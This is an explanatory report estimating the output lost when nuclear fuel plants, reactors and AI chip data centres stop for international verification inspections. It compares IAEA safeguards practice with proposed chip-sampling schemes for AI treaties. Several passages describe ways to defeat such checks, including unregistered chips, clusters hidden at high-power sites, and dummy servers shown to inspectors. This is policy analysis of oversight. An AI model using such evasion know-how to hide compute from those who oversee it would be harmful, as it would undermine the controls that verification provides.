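# What it costs the world economy to stop nuclear plants and chip factories for inspection

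## How an inspection interrupts production and how the loss is measured

Some international inspections require a factory to stop work while inspectors count what is inside it. Nuclear operators have undergone such inspections since the 1960s. A plant that makes fuel for power reactors receives uranium as powder, presses it into pellets, bakes them hard and loads them into metal rods, which workers then bundle into assemblies. On any given day there is uranium at every stage, as well as in rejects waiting for recycling and in scrap. To check whether any of it is missing, inspectors need a count of everything at one moment. If a drum of powder moves from a room they have not reached into one they have finished, they miss it, and if it moves the other way, they count it twice. So the operator stops the lines and keeps the material in place until the inspectors finish.

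*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) quotes International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publications on how long inspections take. A large facility may hold upwards of a hundred tonnes of nuclear material, and checking it can take up to ten IAEA inspectors 7 to 14 days. Most of the roughly 700 facilities under IAEA inspection are checked this way once a year, usually with a shutdown, during which the plant makes no fuel. This report estimates the lost production across the whole industry as a share of world economic output, and considers whether the share would be much different for chip factories.

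### Safeguards, and why they might spread to chips

The IAEA is an intergovernmental organisation based in Vienna. Under its Statute, in force since 1957, it promotes the peaceful use of atomic energy and ensures, as far as it can, that its help is not used for military purposes. Its checks are called safeguards, which its glossary defines as the technical means by which it verifies that states are keeping their agreements with it (IAEA, 2022).

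Most of those promises come from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. The five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) have no such duty, but each has offered some or all of its civilian facilities for inspection, and the IAEA chooses which ones to inspect. According to the IAEA, one motive for these offers was to calm fears that safeguards would put the nuclear industries of states without nuclear weapons at a commercial disadvantage.

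The IAEA has reason to keep disruption low because it depends on the cooperation of the states and operators it inspects. Its *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016) describes partnership with a state as a way to make safeguards cheaper and minimise their impact on nuclear operations, as long as inspectors still reach their objectives. That condition matters because inspectors can take only some of their measurements while a plant is running.

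The link to artificial intelligence comes from proposals for international agreements on how companies and governments develop it. Baker gives the example of a rule that developers should stop training a large model once its ability to carry out cyberattacks reaches a certain level. States would hesitate to accept such a rule without a way to catch cheats. Software is hard to inspect from outside, but hardware is easier because training a model at industrial scale takes thousands of AI chips, the specialised processors that companies run together in data centres. The most advanced of these chips also come from a small number of factories.

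A chip factory, or fab, makes chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon that each carry many chips through weeks of processing. Inspectors would monitor fabs for much the same reason they monitor uranium. If they know how many chips leave the fab and can later find them where their owners say they are, a secret training project has few places to get its hardware. A fab that made more chips than it reported would make every later count unreliable. At the data centre, inspectors would check that the reported chips are still there and that nobody has tampered with them.

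### Four costs of an inspection

"The cost of inspection" can mean at least four things, which behave quite differently.

One cost is the inspectorate's own budget, which covers salaries, flights, laboratories, cameras and seals. Governments pay for most of it, and the spending appears in published accounts. It depends little on the value of what a factory makes. Sending a team of ten for two weeks costs about the same whether the plant produces $1 million or $50 million of goods a day.

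The operator also pays for equipment and for staff to weigh the drums, keep the records, reconcile them before the inspectors arrive and escort the inspectors around the site. Much of this work goes on all year, even in plants that never stop for an inspection. Companies would do part of it anyway to keep track of their material, so the extra cost due to safeguards is hard to isolate.

An inspection that interrupts production also causes a loss of output. This cost depends on the value of the goods, and it can be large even when the inspection itself is cheap. If one inspector needs a line stopped for a day, the factory loses a day of that line's production.

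Finally, inspectors may see things the company wants to keep secret, such as the layout of a process or, in a data centre, software and data. This risk has no market price. A firm might refuse a visit that stops production for one hour because of what an inspector could learn in that time.

Baker similarly groups funding and interruptions under what he calls direct inspection costs, and treats secrecy and security separately. He also discusses the expense of building verification features into chips, which could raise manufacturing costs or slow the chips down. Chip makers and users would bear that expense even if no inspector ever halted a machine.

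The cost to the world economy of stopping a plant is the lost output alone. If a plant pays its 500 workers through a week-long stoppage, adding their wages to the lost sales counts the same money twice, because the plant would have paid them out of those sales. Overtime that staff work to prepare the count is an additional cost, and it belongs with the operator's expenses.

### The formula

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of all final goods and services that the world produces in a year. Expressing a loss as a share of GWP allows comparison between industries of very different sizes. Baker also used this measure because he assumed that governments and firms care more about proportional costs than absolute ones. He argued that a large expansion of chip production would come with enough economic growth to keep the burden in proportion.

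The calculation starts from an industry's annual sales. Dividing them by 365 gives a normal day's sales. Multiplying that by the fraction of the industry that inspections stop, and by the number of days lost there, gives the industry's lost sales for the year. One more factor turns the industry's loss into the economy's loss, and dividing by GWP gives the share:

loss as a share of GWP = *s* × *c* × (*d* / 365) × *k*

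- *s*, the sector share, is the industry's annual sales divided by GWP.
- *c*, the coverage, is the fraction of the industry's output that comes from facilities an inspection stops. It goes by output, so if inspectors stop one plant out of ten and that plant makes half of the industry's goods, *c* is 0.5.
- *d*, the effective days lost, is the output lost because of the stoppage divided by normal daily output. A plant that stands still for five days and then runs at half speed for two has lost six days. If the stoppage also ruins goods worth half a day's production, *d* is 6.5. Where a plant stops more than once a year, the losses add up.
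- *k*, the knock-on factor, is the total loss to the economy divided by the stopped industry's own lost sales. If a plant loses $10 million of sales and recovers $8 million of them by running harder the next month, *k* is 0.2. If it recovers nothing, and a customer who runs out of parts loses a further $15 million of its own output, *k* is 2.5.

The length of an inspection can differ from *d*. If ten inspectors are on site for two weeks, a plant might lose fourteen days of output, or it might lose none if they can work while the lines run or if the plant had planned to be shut anyway.

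In an invented example, an industry's sales equal 1% of GWP, inspections stop all of its facilities for one day a year, and the economy loses exactly what the industry loses. Then *s* is 0.01, the other three values are 1, and the loss is 0.01 / 365, or about 0.0027% of GWP. If inspections instead stop facilities with 40% of the industry's output for six effective days each, and the facilities later make up half of the lost sales, the loss is 0.01 × 0.4 × 6/365 × 0.5, or about 0.0033%. The loss is only slightly larger despite the much longer stoppage, because fewer facilities stop and they recover some of their lost sales.

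Because the four factors are multiplied together, their errors multiply too. If the estimate for each factor is twice the true value, the product is sixteen times the true value. This is a good reason to examine the evidence for each factor separately before trusting the product.

### Sales and value added

Dividing an industry's sales by GWP to get its sector share overstates what the industry itself contributes, because GWP counts only value added. Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* uses the standard definition of gross domestic product, which is the total value added in producing goods and services. Value added is what a business earns from its sales minus what it paid other businesses for inputs.

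In an economy with three firms, a mine sells $20 of uranium to a fuel plant, the fuel plant sells $50 of fuel to a power station, and the power station sells $100 of electricity to households. Sales total $170, but the economy's output is only the $100 of electricity that households receive. Each firm's value added is its sales minus the cost of its inputs, which is $20 for the mine, $30 for the fuel plant and $50 for the power station, also totaling $100. The fuel plant's sales equal 50% of output, but it contributes only 30%. The three firms' sales add up to 170% of output, so sales can't measure each firm's share of it.

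The main reason to use sales is that companies and trade bodies publish them, whereas calculating value added requires knowing what each firm bought. The extra $20 in the sales figure can also be a real loss. When the fuel plant stops, the uranium it would have used stays in the drum. If the mine keeps digging and somebody uses the uranium later, the world loses only the fuel plant's $30. If the mine has to stop as well, the loss is the full $50 in sales. Ruined goods also raise the loss above value added, because the plant has already paid for the material in them and cannot get it back.

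Setting *k* to 1 therefore means, in the simplest reading, that nobody saves any inputs, nobody makes up the lost production, and no customer runs short. Real stoppages will differ in several ways, some of which raise the loss and some of which lower it.

The same three firms also show how sales can be counted twice. Adding fuel sales to electricity sales to measure the nuclear industry counts the fuel twice, because the price of the electricity already includes it. The same problem arises with chips, because many companies that design AI chips pay a fab to make them, and the price of the finished processor includes the fab's charge. A sector's share should be calculated from sales at one stage of the supply chain, preferably the stage that the inspection stops.

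### World output in dollars

In April, the *Statistical Appendix* (2026) of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) put world output at $118.2 trillion for 2025 and projected $126.3 trillion for 2026. The forecasts that accompany the October edition of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) are a little higher. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), which ranks countries using those forecasts, shows world output passing $128 trillion by the end of the year.

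With GWP at $128 trillion, 1% is $1.28 trillion and 0.001% is about $1.3 billion. The world produces about $350 billion a day. The hypothetical industry that loses one day of production a year loses about $3.5 billion, or 0.0027% of GWP.

These figures use market exchange rates, as companies do when they convert foreign sales to dollars. The IMF also publishes a series adjusted for differences in price levels between countries, which puts world output in 2026 at $222.8 trillion. Dividing chip sales by that figure would understate the industry's share of world output by over 40%. World output in 2023 was $107.2 trillion, so dividing 2026 sales by 2023 output would overstate the share by nearly a fifth. Much of the growth in the dollar figure comes from changes in prices and exchange rates. The IMF's April projection for 2026 shows world output rising almost 7% in dollars but only 2.6% in real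 terms.

Baker estimated the cost of interruptions at nuclear facilities at 0.002% of gross world product, or about $2.6 billion a year in today's money. His estimate for inspections of AI chips was 0.006%, or about $7.7 billion a year, which covers processors out of use in data centres. Baker assumed that inspectors could verify a fab's production without interrupting it, and noted that costs could be much higher if they could not.

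## The 2023 estimate for nuclear plants and AI chips

Baker roughly calculated both percentages in an appendix to his report. He wanted to know whether states that tolerate nuclear safeguards would find inspections of AI chips much more burdensome. He concluded that the direct costs would be lower or roughly similar, defining "roughly similar" as less than ten times larger.

Written out in full, his argument about interruptions goes like this:

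1. Sales of nuclear energy equal 0.4% of GWP.
2. The average nuclear facility loses two days of production a year to IAEA inspections.
3. Safeguards interruptions therefore cost 0.4% × 2/365, or 0.002% of GWP, and states have accepted that.
4. A serious violation of an AI agreement takes at least 10,000 AI chips running for a year.
5. Inspectors have a 90% chance of catching it if they examine a large enough random sample of the world's AI chips each year.
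6. Examining one chip puts 100 chips out of use for a day.
7. AI chips produce all of GWP.
8. Inspectors can verify how many chips the fabs make without interrupting them.
9. Inspections of AI chips therefore cost about 0.006% of GWP, three times the nuclear figure and well under ten times.

Baker knew that the seventh premise was false. He called it very conservative and used it so that the estimate would be too high rather than too low.

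The four factors for the nuclear line are *s* = 0.004, *c* = 1, *d* = 2 and *k* = 1. For the chip line, they are *s* = 1, *c* = 0.023, *d* = 1 and *k* = 1.

The two days in the nuclear line are an assumption. In a footnote, Baker cites the IAEA article that is the source for the 7 to 14 days for a large inventory check, but the article gives no average for how long operations stop, and he doesn't derive the two days from it. Like the 0.4%, the two days need to be checked against what happens at real plants.

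He also compared the two regimes by the number of inspections and by the number of items examined relative to GWP, neither of which takes stoppages into account. The IAEA carried out 2,900 field inspections in 2019 and 2020, while estimates of the number of large data centres ranged from 100 to 1,000, and fewer still would hold cutting-edge AI chips. For the second measure, he counted 25,000 seals for the IAEA and estimated about 140,000 other items by assuming that inspectors examine 250 at each of 560 facilities. For AI, he assumed a stock of 2.5 billion chips, far above production at the time, and got 58,000 to 580,000 examinations a year. The top of that range is only three and a half times the IAEA's total.

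### How many chips inspectors would examine

The chip part of the estimate depends on an idea from *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). Each AI chip would run built-in software that, at random moments, records a fingerprint of the model the chip is working on. An inspector would confirm the chip's serial number, read the log and look for signs of tampering. Large training runs use thousands of chips, and one incriminating log is enough to expose a run, so inspectors don't need to check most chips.

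Baker calculated the size of the sample with a slightly simplified version of Shavit's formula:

*n* = *F* × ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *M*/*N*)

- *n* is the number of chips that inspectors examine in a year.
- *F* is the number of times a year that they repeat the exercise.
- *p* is the probability of catching a violation each time.
- *M* is the number of chips that a serious violation needs.
- *N* is the total number of chips from which inspectors draw the sample.
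- ln is the natural logarithm.

If *M* of the *N* chips took part in a violation, a random draw misses them with probability 1 − *M*/*N*, and *n* independent draws all miss with probability (1 − *M*/*N*)ⁿ. Setting this last probability equal to 1 − *p*, the risk of failure that inspectors will tolerate, and solving for *n* gives the formula for one round. The formula is for draws in which inspectors could pick the same chip twice, so the sample is slightly larger than it has to be.

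The low end of Baker's range for the world's stock is *N* = 600,000 chips. With *M* = 10,000, one chip in 60 took part in the violation. For a 90% chance of detection, inspectors must examine ln(0.1) / ln(1 − 1/60) = −2.303 / −0.0168 = 137 chips, or 0.023% of the stock. If each examination idles 100 chips for a day, 2.3% of all chips lose one day out of 365, which cuts the chips' yearly output by 0.006%.

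The upper end of Baker's range was 600 billion chips, a million times more, but the share that inspectors must sample hardly changes. When *M* is small compared with *N*, ln(1 − *M*/*N*) is very close to −*M*/*N*, so a single round requires about 2.3 × *N*/*M* examinations. Dividing by *N* gives a sampled share of about 2.3/*M*. If the stock doubles, each draw is half as likely to hit a violating chip, so inspectors draw twice as many and the sampled share stays the same. Because the share depends on how many chips a violation needs, Baker could ignore how many chips the world would end up making.

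The estimate also depends on how certain and how fast detection must be. Raising the chance of detection from 90% to 99% doubles the sample, because ln(0.01) is twice ln(0.1). Requiring a 90% chance in every month, instead of over the whole year, multiplies the sample by twelve and raises the estimate from 0.006% to about 0.075%.

*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) uses a standard result from the mathematics of inspection, that a rational state cheats only if its chance of being caught is below gain/(gain + penalty). A 90% chance of detection therefore deters a state unless the gain is more than nine times the penalty. Some governments might value a lead in AI more highly than that, but raising the detection probability costs fairly little compared with lowering *M*.

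### What one examination interrupts

Baker's sample of 0.023% is small compared with ordinary repairs. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, propose that the US export-control agency ask owners at random to send in particular chips, by serial number, within a day or two. They argue that this would be little burden, since data centres already have routines for replacing failed chips. A US supercomputing centre with 1,056 AI chips replaced about 0.45% of them a year, roughly twenty times Baker's sample. The agency could also lend owners chips from a reserve while it examines theirs, so hardly any output would be lost.

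On that evidence, 100 idle chips per examination looks high, but there are reasons to keep a figure of that size. Chips usually sit in servers of eight, and removing a whole server for two weeks loses the owner 112 chip-days, slightly more than Baker allowed. Chips in a large training run also work in sync. Shavit worries that even the brief pauses for logging could become expensive if every other chip in the run has to wait, and removing a server without a spare would make them wait longer.

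Checks that are hard to fool may also take longer. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, which Avellar and Grunewald describe, the scheme involved showing inspectors dummy servers with real-looking labels and serial-number stickers. An inspector who only read the stickers wouldn't need to stop any equipment, but wouldn't have detected the dummies. Avellar and Grunewald recommend testing whether the equipment works and, for stronger proof, having a powered-on chip identify itself cryptographically.

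Inspecting chips could require a lot of travel. *How to Catch a GPU*, by Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. With that figure and Baker's other inputs, inspectors would examine about 4,650 chips a year. If the chips are in 1,000 data centres, inspectors would examine an average of fewer than five per site, but a random sample could send them to nearly every site. States have often agreed to far fewer visits. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), by Akash Wasil and colleagues, models data-centre inspections on the New START treaty between the United States and Russia, which allowed 18 inspections a year. Shipping chips to a neutral site, which Shavit also suggests, would avoid most of the visits.

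By far the largest distortion in the chip estimate comes from treating AI chips as the whole world economy. The estimate should instead use the annual revenue from running the chips as a share of GWP, because inspectors interrupt that activity. If that share were 1%, a round number chosen for illustration, the loss would fall from 0.006% of GWP to 0.00006%. In a $128 trillion economy, that is about $80 million a year, one thirty-fifth of Baker's nuclear figure. Each examination would have to idle 3,500 chips for a day, instead of 100, for the chip loss to equal the nuclear one.

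### Violations that need fewer chips

The assumption of 10,000 chips affects the estimate in the other direction. Baker supported it by pointing to PaLM, a language model that Google trained on about 6,000 chips over two months. That is equivalent to about 1,000 chips running for a year, so his threshold would fit a rule against training runs ten times as large. Newer chips each do more work, and better training methods need less computing, so fewer chips are needed to reach a given capability.

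Shavit's example shows how much this matters. It concerns training runs of about 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the usual measure of how much computing a run takes. In the full formula, the number of violating chips is *H*/(*a* × *T*), where *H* is the size of the run in FLOP, *a* is how many FLOP one chip can do in a day and *T* is the length of the run in days. A chip three times as fast as Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 2.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP a day, so a year-long run of this size needs only about 105 chips.

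The formula also allows for chips that saved no fingerprint. If chips save one every ten days on average, 95% of the chips in the run will have saved at least one after 30 days. For a world stock of 10 million chips and a 90% chance of detection, Shavit calculates that inspectors would need to examine 232,000 chips a year. That is 2.3% of the stock, a hundred times Baker's share. At 1,000 chips each, this would take about 232 inspectors, and the IAEA had 280 in 2021. The inspectorate therefore looks affordable, but the interruptions may not be. If each examination idles 100 chips for a day, 232,000 examinations would take up 23.2 million chip-days, more than two days for every chip in the world.

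Inspectors could avoid some of that waste by examining all the sampled chips in a group of 100 during one stop. Suppose a violation needs exactly 100 chips. A given group of 100 then has a 10% chance of containing no sampled chip, the same as the chance that the violating chips all escape the sample. The other 90% of groups each contain at least one sampled chip, so 90% of the world's chips stand idle for a day. More generally, if a violation needs *M* chips, the sample catches it with probability *p*, and each examination stops a group of *g* chips, the fraction of chips that stop is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*g*/*M*).

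The following figures use that formula with *g* = 100, one sampling round a year and a 90% chance of detection.

| Chips a violation needs (*M*) | Chips examined, out of 20.2 million | Share of all chips idle for a day | Loss if AI chips are all of GWP | Loss if AI chips are 1% of GWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4,650 | 2.3% | 0.006% | 0.00006% |
| 1,000 | 46,500 | 21% | 0.06% | 0.0006% |
| 100 | 465,000 | 90% | 0.25% | 0.0025% |
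| 16 | 2.9 million | nearly all | 0.27% | 0.0027% |

The loss levels off because no chip has to stop more than once in each round. Stopping every AI chip in the world for one day costs 1/365, or 0.27%, of what they produce in a year. If that production is 1% of GWP, the stop costs about 0.0027% of GWP, only slightly more than the 0.002% that Baker estimated for nuclear safeguards. If it is 10% of GWP, the stop costs 0.027%, over twelve times the nuclear figure, and Baker's conclusion would no longer hold.

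### The threshold in a draft agreement

The last row of the table comes from a treaty proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). States would have to declare every cluster of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s and keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The draft also bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which 16 H100s would take two years to reach. Hiding a cluster just over the 16-H100 limit would already violate the treaty, so *M* is about 16. *M* is smaller when counted in newer chips. Parshall estimates that a single server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips is equivalent to about 18 H100s.

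With *M* at 16, inspectors would have to examine 14% of all chips every year. If each examination stopped its own group of 100 chips, chips would stand idle for an average of 14 days a year, and the world would lose nearly 4% of its AI output. If inspectors instead stopped each group once and counted everything in it, the loss would be less than a tenth as large.

Random sampling with separate stops idles 2.3 × *g*/*M* days' worth of output per chip, where *g* is the number of chips idled per examination and *M* is the number a violation needs. A full count idles one day's worth, so sampling idles less only when *M* is more than 2.3 times *g*. If each examination idles 100 chips, sampling loses its advantage once a violation needs fewer than about 230 chips. If it idles only a server of eight, the limit is about 18 chips, which is still above the draft's threshold. Basing *M* on the ban on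 training runs doesn't help much either, since 32 H100s can do 10²⁴ FLOP in a year.

Below that point, sampling would no longer save output, but it would still save labour. Examining 2.9 million chips at Shavit's rate would take 2,900 inspectors, about ten times as many as the IAEA had, while examining all 20.2 million would take 20,200.

The draft by Scher and colleagues would have states update their register of chips every 90 days and accept continuous on-site verification rather than occasional sampling, with inspectors, cameras, power measurements and reruns of declared work. Four full counts a year, each idling every chip for a day, would cost 0.011% of GWP if AI chips generate 1% of it. That is five times Baker's nuclear figure, so it would still pass his test.

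A different provision could cost far more. It requires chips to be switched off for as long as inspectors can't tell whether the chips are doing something the treaty forbids. If a tenth of the world's AI chips were off for a year, the loss would be 0.1% of GWP, using the same 1% share, which is more than forty times the nuclear figure. This loss would result from weak verification technology, and changing the sample size would not reduce it. The draft also lets its technical body limit how fast chips run and how quickly they exchange data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, warns that badly set limits could make existing models less efficient to run, and that blocking uses that move a lot of data, such as generating images, would be costly.

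### Chips that inspectors don't know about

Whatever the threshold, sampling also cannot find chips that nobody registered. Inspectors draw from a register, so they can discover only that a listed chip is missing or has a suspicious log. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier chips to the companies that own them. They expect that further work could trace many of the rest and leave around a million unaccounted for, enough for a hundred violations of the size Baker assumed. They expect finding hidden clusters to be the first enforcement task to become unworkable as the permitted size shrinks.

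Parshall applies random inspection to this problem by sampling buildings instead of chips. A cluster of 16 H100s continuously draws about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American homes, and usually stands out on its own electricity meter, so it has to be hidden at a site that already uses a lot of power. About 235,000 sites in the United States could each hide one. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 131 clusters, and about 2,650 visits a year would give inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one within two years. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need only 13, so the same chance would require about 24,000 visits a year, somewhat fewer than the 30,000 that the US workplace-safety agency carries out.

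One hidden cluster is enough for a run at the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. By the same arithmetic, inspectors would have to visit about 110,000 sites a year and would search nearly all of them. These sites would be factories and offices that have nothing to do with AI. An inspector looking for a rack of servers probably wouldn't need to stop work there, so the lost output might be small even though the searches would be expensive.

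No one seems to have published a revision or rebuttal of Baker's percentages since 2023. Researchers have mostly moved on to asking whether verification can work at all. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers rules on the use of thousands of chips for several months. Some of its methods would attach monitoring devices to the chips or to the cables between them, so inspectors could check the work without taking chips out of service. The devices still need development, and some existing chips might need replacing. These methods would shift the cost of verification from lost days to equipment.

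For AI chips, the 2023 estimate covers only those already in data centres and leaves out lost production at the fabs that make them. For fabs, Baker suggested monitoring what goes into and comes out of the machines. He thought costs could be "much higher" if that didn't work, but he didn't estimate them. A fab that stops can lose far more than the output from the hours it is idle.

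## How long safeguards inspections stop nuclear facilities

Baker assumes in the nuclear estimate that the average facility loses two days of production a year to inspections. The actual loss depends mainly on the form of the facility's uranium. A power reactor's uranium is in fuel assemblies, which an inspector can count and identify one by one. In a fuel plant, much of the uranium is loose, so someone has to collect, weigh and sample it. The IAEA calls a reactor an item facility and a fuel plant a bulk-handling facility.

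Item facilities are far more common. According to the IAEA's 1985 survey of its practice at each type of plant, *IAEA Safeguards: Implementation at Nuclear Fuel Cycle Facilities*, safeguards then covered about 115 light-water reactors (the standard power reactor), 30 power reactors that refuel while running, 150 research reactors, 25 experimental assemblies for reactor physics and 30 separate stores. They also covered about 40 plants that converted uranium or made it into ordinary reactor fuel, and six plants that reprocessed spent fuel. Only these last two groups, little more than a tenth of the roughly 400 facilities, might have had to halt an industrial process for a count. Powder is still harder to count than fuel assemblies, though the mix of facilities has surely changed since 1985.

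### What happens during a count

A fuel plant goes through two counts, and only one of them belongs to the inspectors. In physical inventory taking, the operator measures and lists all the nuclear material on site. In physical inventory verification, inspectors test that list against a random sample of the material. The 1985 survey and a later guide by the IAEA (2014), *Safeguards Implementation Practices Guide on Facilitating IAEA Verification Activities*, give roughly this sequence:

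1. The operator stops production, closes the books and keeps any further movement of material to a minimum.
2. Workers clean out the process lines, so that little uranium remains in pipes and machines, and measure the scrap that comes out.
3. They gather the material at agreed measuring points, tag it and draw up an itemised list.
4. Inspectors divide the list into groups of similar items and pick a random sample from each. They weigh containers, measure radiation and ask the operator to take samples for a laboratory.
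5. The operator leaves the stock as it is until the inspectors have finished.

Inspectors can begin their checks while the operator is still counting, which shortens the wait at the end. The IAEA's 2014 guide gives the example of an operator who sends an electronic list in advance, sorted into the inspectors' groups, so they can start work when they arrive.

The guide is advisory, and it allows for plants that can't be emptied completely. Operators can estimate how much material has to stay in the lines from operating records, such as the volume and concentration in each tank. They may also consider maintenance needs, radiation doses to staff and start-up requirements. Two plants under the same safeguards rules could therefore lose quite different amounts of output.

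In a 1983 lecture for Los Alamos National Laboratory's *International Training Course on Implementation of State Systems of Accounting*, H. Kuroi described a Japanese plant with a capacity of 570 tonnes of uranium a year. To meet safeguards requirements, the plant had to take inventory twice a year with the process completely shut down, and no material could move between accounting areas after the books closed. Workers cleaned the equipment thoroughly and estimated what remained in machines they couldn't take apart. They then identified every item and reweighed a random selection. A plant could qualify for fewer counts if it handled less than 300 tonnes a year and kept very accurate accounts.

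How often these counts take place depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon. In a 1980 paper on its safeguards practice, the IAEA put that time at about a year for low-enriched uranium, which is used in ordinary reactor fuel, and at days or weeks for separated plutonium. One or two full counts a year are therefore enough for an ordinary fuel plant, while a plutonium plant needs much more frequent checks.

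### How long fuel plants stand still

Production at an ordinary fuel plant usually stops for "a few days" during the operator's inventory, according to the IAEA's 1985 survey. These plants ran three shifts a day and shut down one to four times a year, for inventories or other reasons.

In the survey, verifying the yearly inventory at a medium-sized plant took about 30 inspector-days, or three days for a team of ten. An inspector-day is up to eight hours on site by one person. Baker quotes IAEA figures of up to ten inspectors for 7 to 14 days, which is as many as 70 to 140 inspector-days. Larger plants or heavier checks since 1985 might explain the difference. Either way, inspectors can be on site for much longer than the lines are stopped.

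An IAEA visit to Combustion Engineering's fuel plant in Windsor, Connecticut, ran from Monday 10 to Friday 14 October 1983, and the company took its inventory on the Thursday. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear plants, sent an inspector to accompany the four IAEA inspectors and their section chief (NRC 1983). The IAEA inspectors worked out their samples as the inventory lists came in. The company sampled three powders and seven pellets, and duplicates went to the IAEA's laboratory in Austria. The NRC left comparing the laboratory results for later.

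The NRC didn't record when production stopped or restarted. If the lines stopped for Thursday's count and the stock stayed in place until the visit ended on Friday, the plant lost two days, plus any time spent cleaning beforehand. The inspectors would then have added at most a day to the stoppage.

These checks were routine by the late 1980s. Zuccaro-Labellarte, Wredberg and Gough (1988) reported in *IAEA Physical Inventory Verification Procedures Implemented at US and Canadian Fuel Fabrication Plants* that the IAEA's senior staff for the region had experience of about 50 inventory verifications there between 1978 and 1987.

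Inspectors also made many visits without doing a full count. *An operator's experience and lessons learned in implementation of IAEA safeguards* describes seven inspections in 18 months at Exxon's fuel plant in Richland, Washington. *Combustion Engineering, Inc. experience under IAEA safeguards* describes ten in 22 months at another plant, so each plant was inspected roughly every ten weeks. Exxon's staff concluded that safeguards were "not overly burdensome", whereas a three-day stop for each inspection would have lost the plant about 14 days of production a year.

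The IAEA's typical plan for such a plant helps explain that conclusion. Only one of the twelve inspections each year verifies the whole inventory. The other eleven take 40 inspector-days in total and cover records, shipments and parts of the stock. However, Exxon's conclusion is one company's opinion, based on a plant that had good relations with the inspectors, and it includes no figure for lost output.

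### Stoppages that would happen anyway

*d* includes only the extra days a plant is stopped for safeguards, not the time it would have stopped anyway for its own inventory count.

Operators also take inventory of nuclear material for their own purposes. Kuroi told the Los Alamos course that the difference between recorded and measured stock was very important to plant management because it showed whether the accounting system worked. The same system served quality control, process control and safety. The Japanese plant also took an interim inventory at the end of each fuel order to settle that project's accounts.

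National regulators also want nuclear material counted. In July 1989 an NRC inspector spent five days at Combustion Engineering's other fuel plant, in Hematite, Missouri, on a routine inspection of measurement systems and the physical inventory (NRC, 1989). The United States has its own accounting rules for nuclear material, and the IAEA has inspected only a few of its plants. *Impact of Selection of a Nuclear Facility in the United States* (Hanks, 2014) counts 13 NRC-licensed facilities that the IAEA selected and inspected between 1980 and 2005: six power reactors, five fuel plants and two projects that diluted highly enriched uranium. International safeguards therefore probably don't cause most of the inventory stoppage at an American fuel plant.

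It is harder to say what would happen without safeguards in a country like Japan, since a national rule that makes a plant stop may exist partly because of the treaty. The treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to run a national accounting system, and their safeguards agreements require that system to include procedures for physical inventories.

The downtime attributed to safeguards depends heavily on how many inventories a plant would take without them. Suppose a plant stops twice a year to take inventory, each time for four days of counting and one extra day for the inspectors, or ten days in all. If it would have done both counts anyway, safeguards account for two of those days. If it would have done only one, they account for six, and if it would have done neither, they account for all ten.

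### Power reactors

The timing is much more favourable for a light-water reactor, which runs for 12 to 18 months and then shuts down so that the operator can replace a fifth to a third of the fuel and carry out maintenance. This refuelling outage lasted about six weeks, according to the IAEA's 1985 survey. Inspectors verify the inventory after the new fuel is loaded and before the operator closes the reactor vessel. They can then seal the shield above the vessel so that they can tell at the next visit whether anyone has opened the reactor.

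If the reactor runs for more than a year without refuelling, the inspectors wait for the next planned shutdown and then do the full core check at an interim inspection, rather than asking the operator to shut down early.

Inspectors could still cause a loss by delaying the restart. The main check takes 5 to 8 inspector-days and covers the fresh fuel, the core and the spent fuel pool, but only the core becomes inaccessible when the reactor vessel closes. If a third of the work concerns the core, two inspectors could finish that part in about a day. That day would reduce the plant's electricity output only if all the other outage work were already finished. A six-week outage leaves plenty of slack, though a much shorter one would leave less.

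At stations with several reactors, an operator could also borrow fuel from one reactor to hide that fuel is missing from another. The IAEA therefore checks all the reactors at the same time or, while checking one, watches the others especially carefully with cameras and seals. Checking every core at once would mean shutting down reactors that didn't need refuelling, so the cameras and seals may save a good deal of output.

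Some power reactors, such as the Canadian CANDU design, don't stop to refuel. Machines load and unload small fuel bundles while the reactor runs. Inspectors can't reach the core, so they verify it indirectly. An automatic counter registers spent bundles as they leave, and cameras and radiation monitors cover the routes to the storage pool. As long as nothing looks wrong, the IAEA assumes that as much fuel went into the core as came out.

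This takes more of the inspectors' time but does not reduce generation. A 600-megawatt reactor of this type needed 40 to 50 inspector-days a year, about three times as many as a light-water reactor. Large experimental assemblies needed 170 to 280, more than most fuel plants, but they produce nothing for sale, so inspector-days are a poor guide to lost output.

### Enrichment, reprocessing and plutonium fuel

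Enrichment plants handle uranium in bulk, but taking inventory is easier there than at fuel plants. Gas centrifuges contain little uranium at any one time, and most of the stock is outside them in large steel cylinders. For the yearly count, the operator directs the flows into measured or newly emptied containers, and inspectors then weigh and sample some of them. The gas inside the centrifuges stays in place. The IAEA's 1985 survey did not call for a shutdown, but it described these procedures as preliminary because inspectors had little experience with such plants.

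Reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium and uranium from spent fuel, work in campaigns. The IAEA's example plant operates for 250 days a year and is shut for the other 115. Operators clean out the plant and take inventory between campaigns, normally twice a year. If the gap between campaigns is long enough, they can do this without losing extra output. Inspectors are on duty around the clock during a campaign, which accounts for 750 of the plant's 850 inspector-days, but their presence doesn't by itself delay processing.

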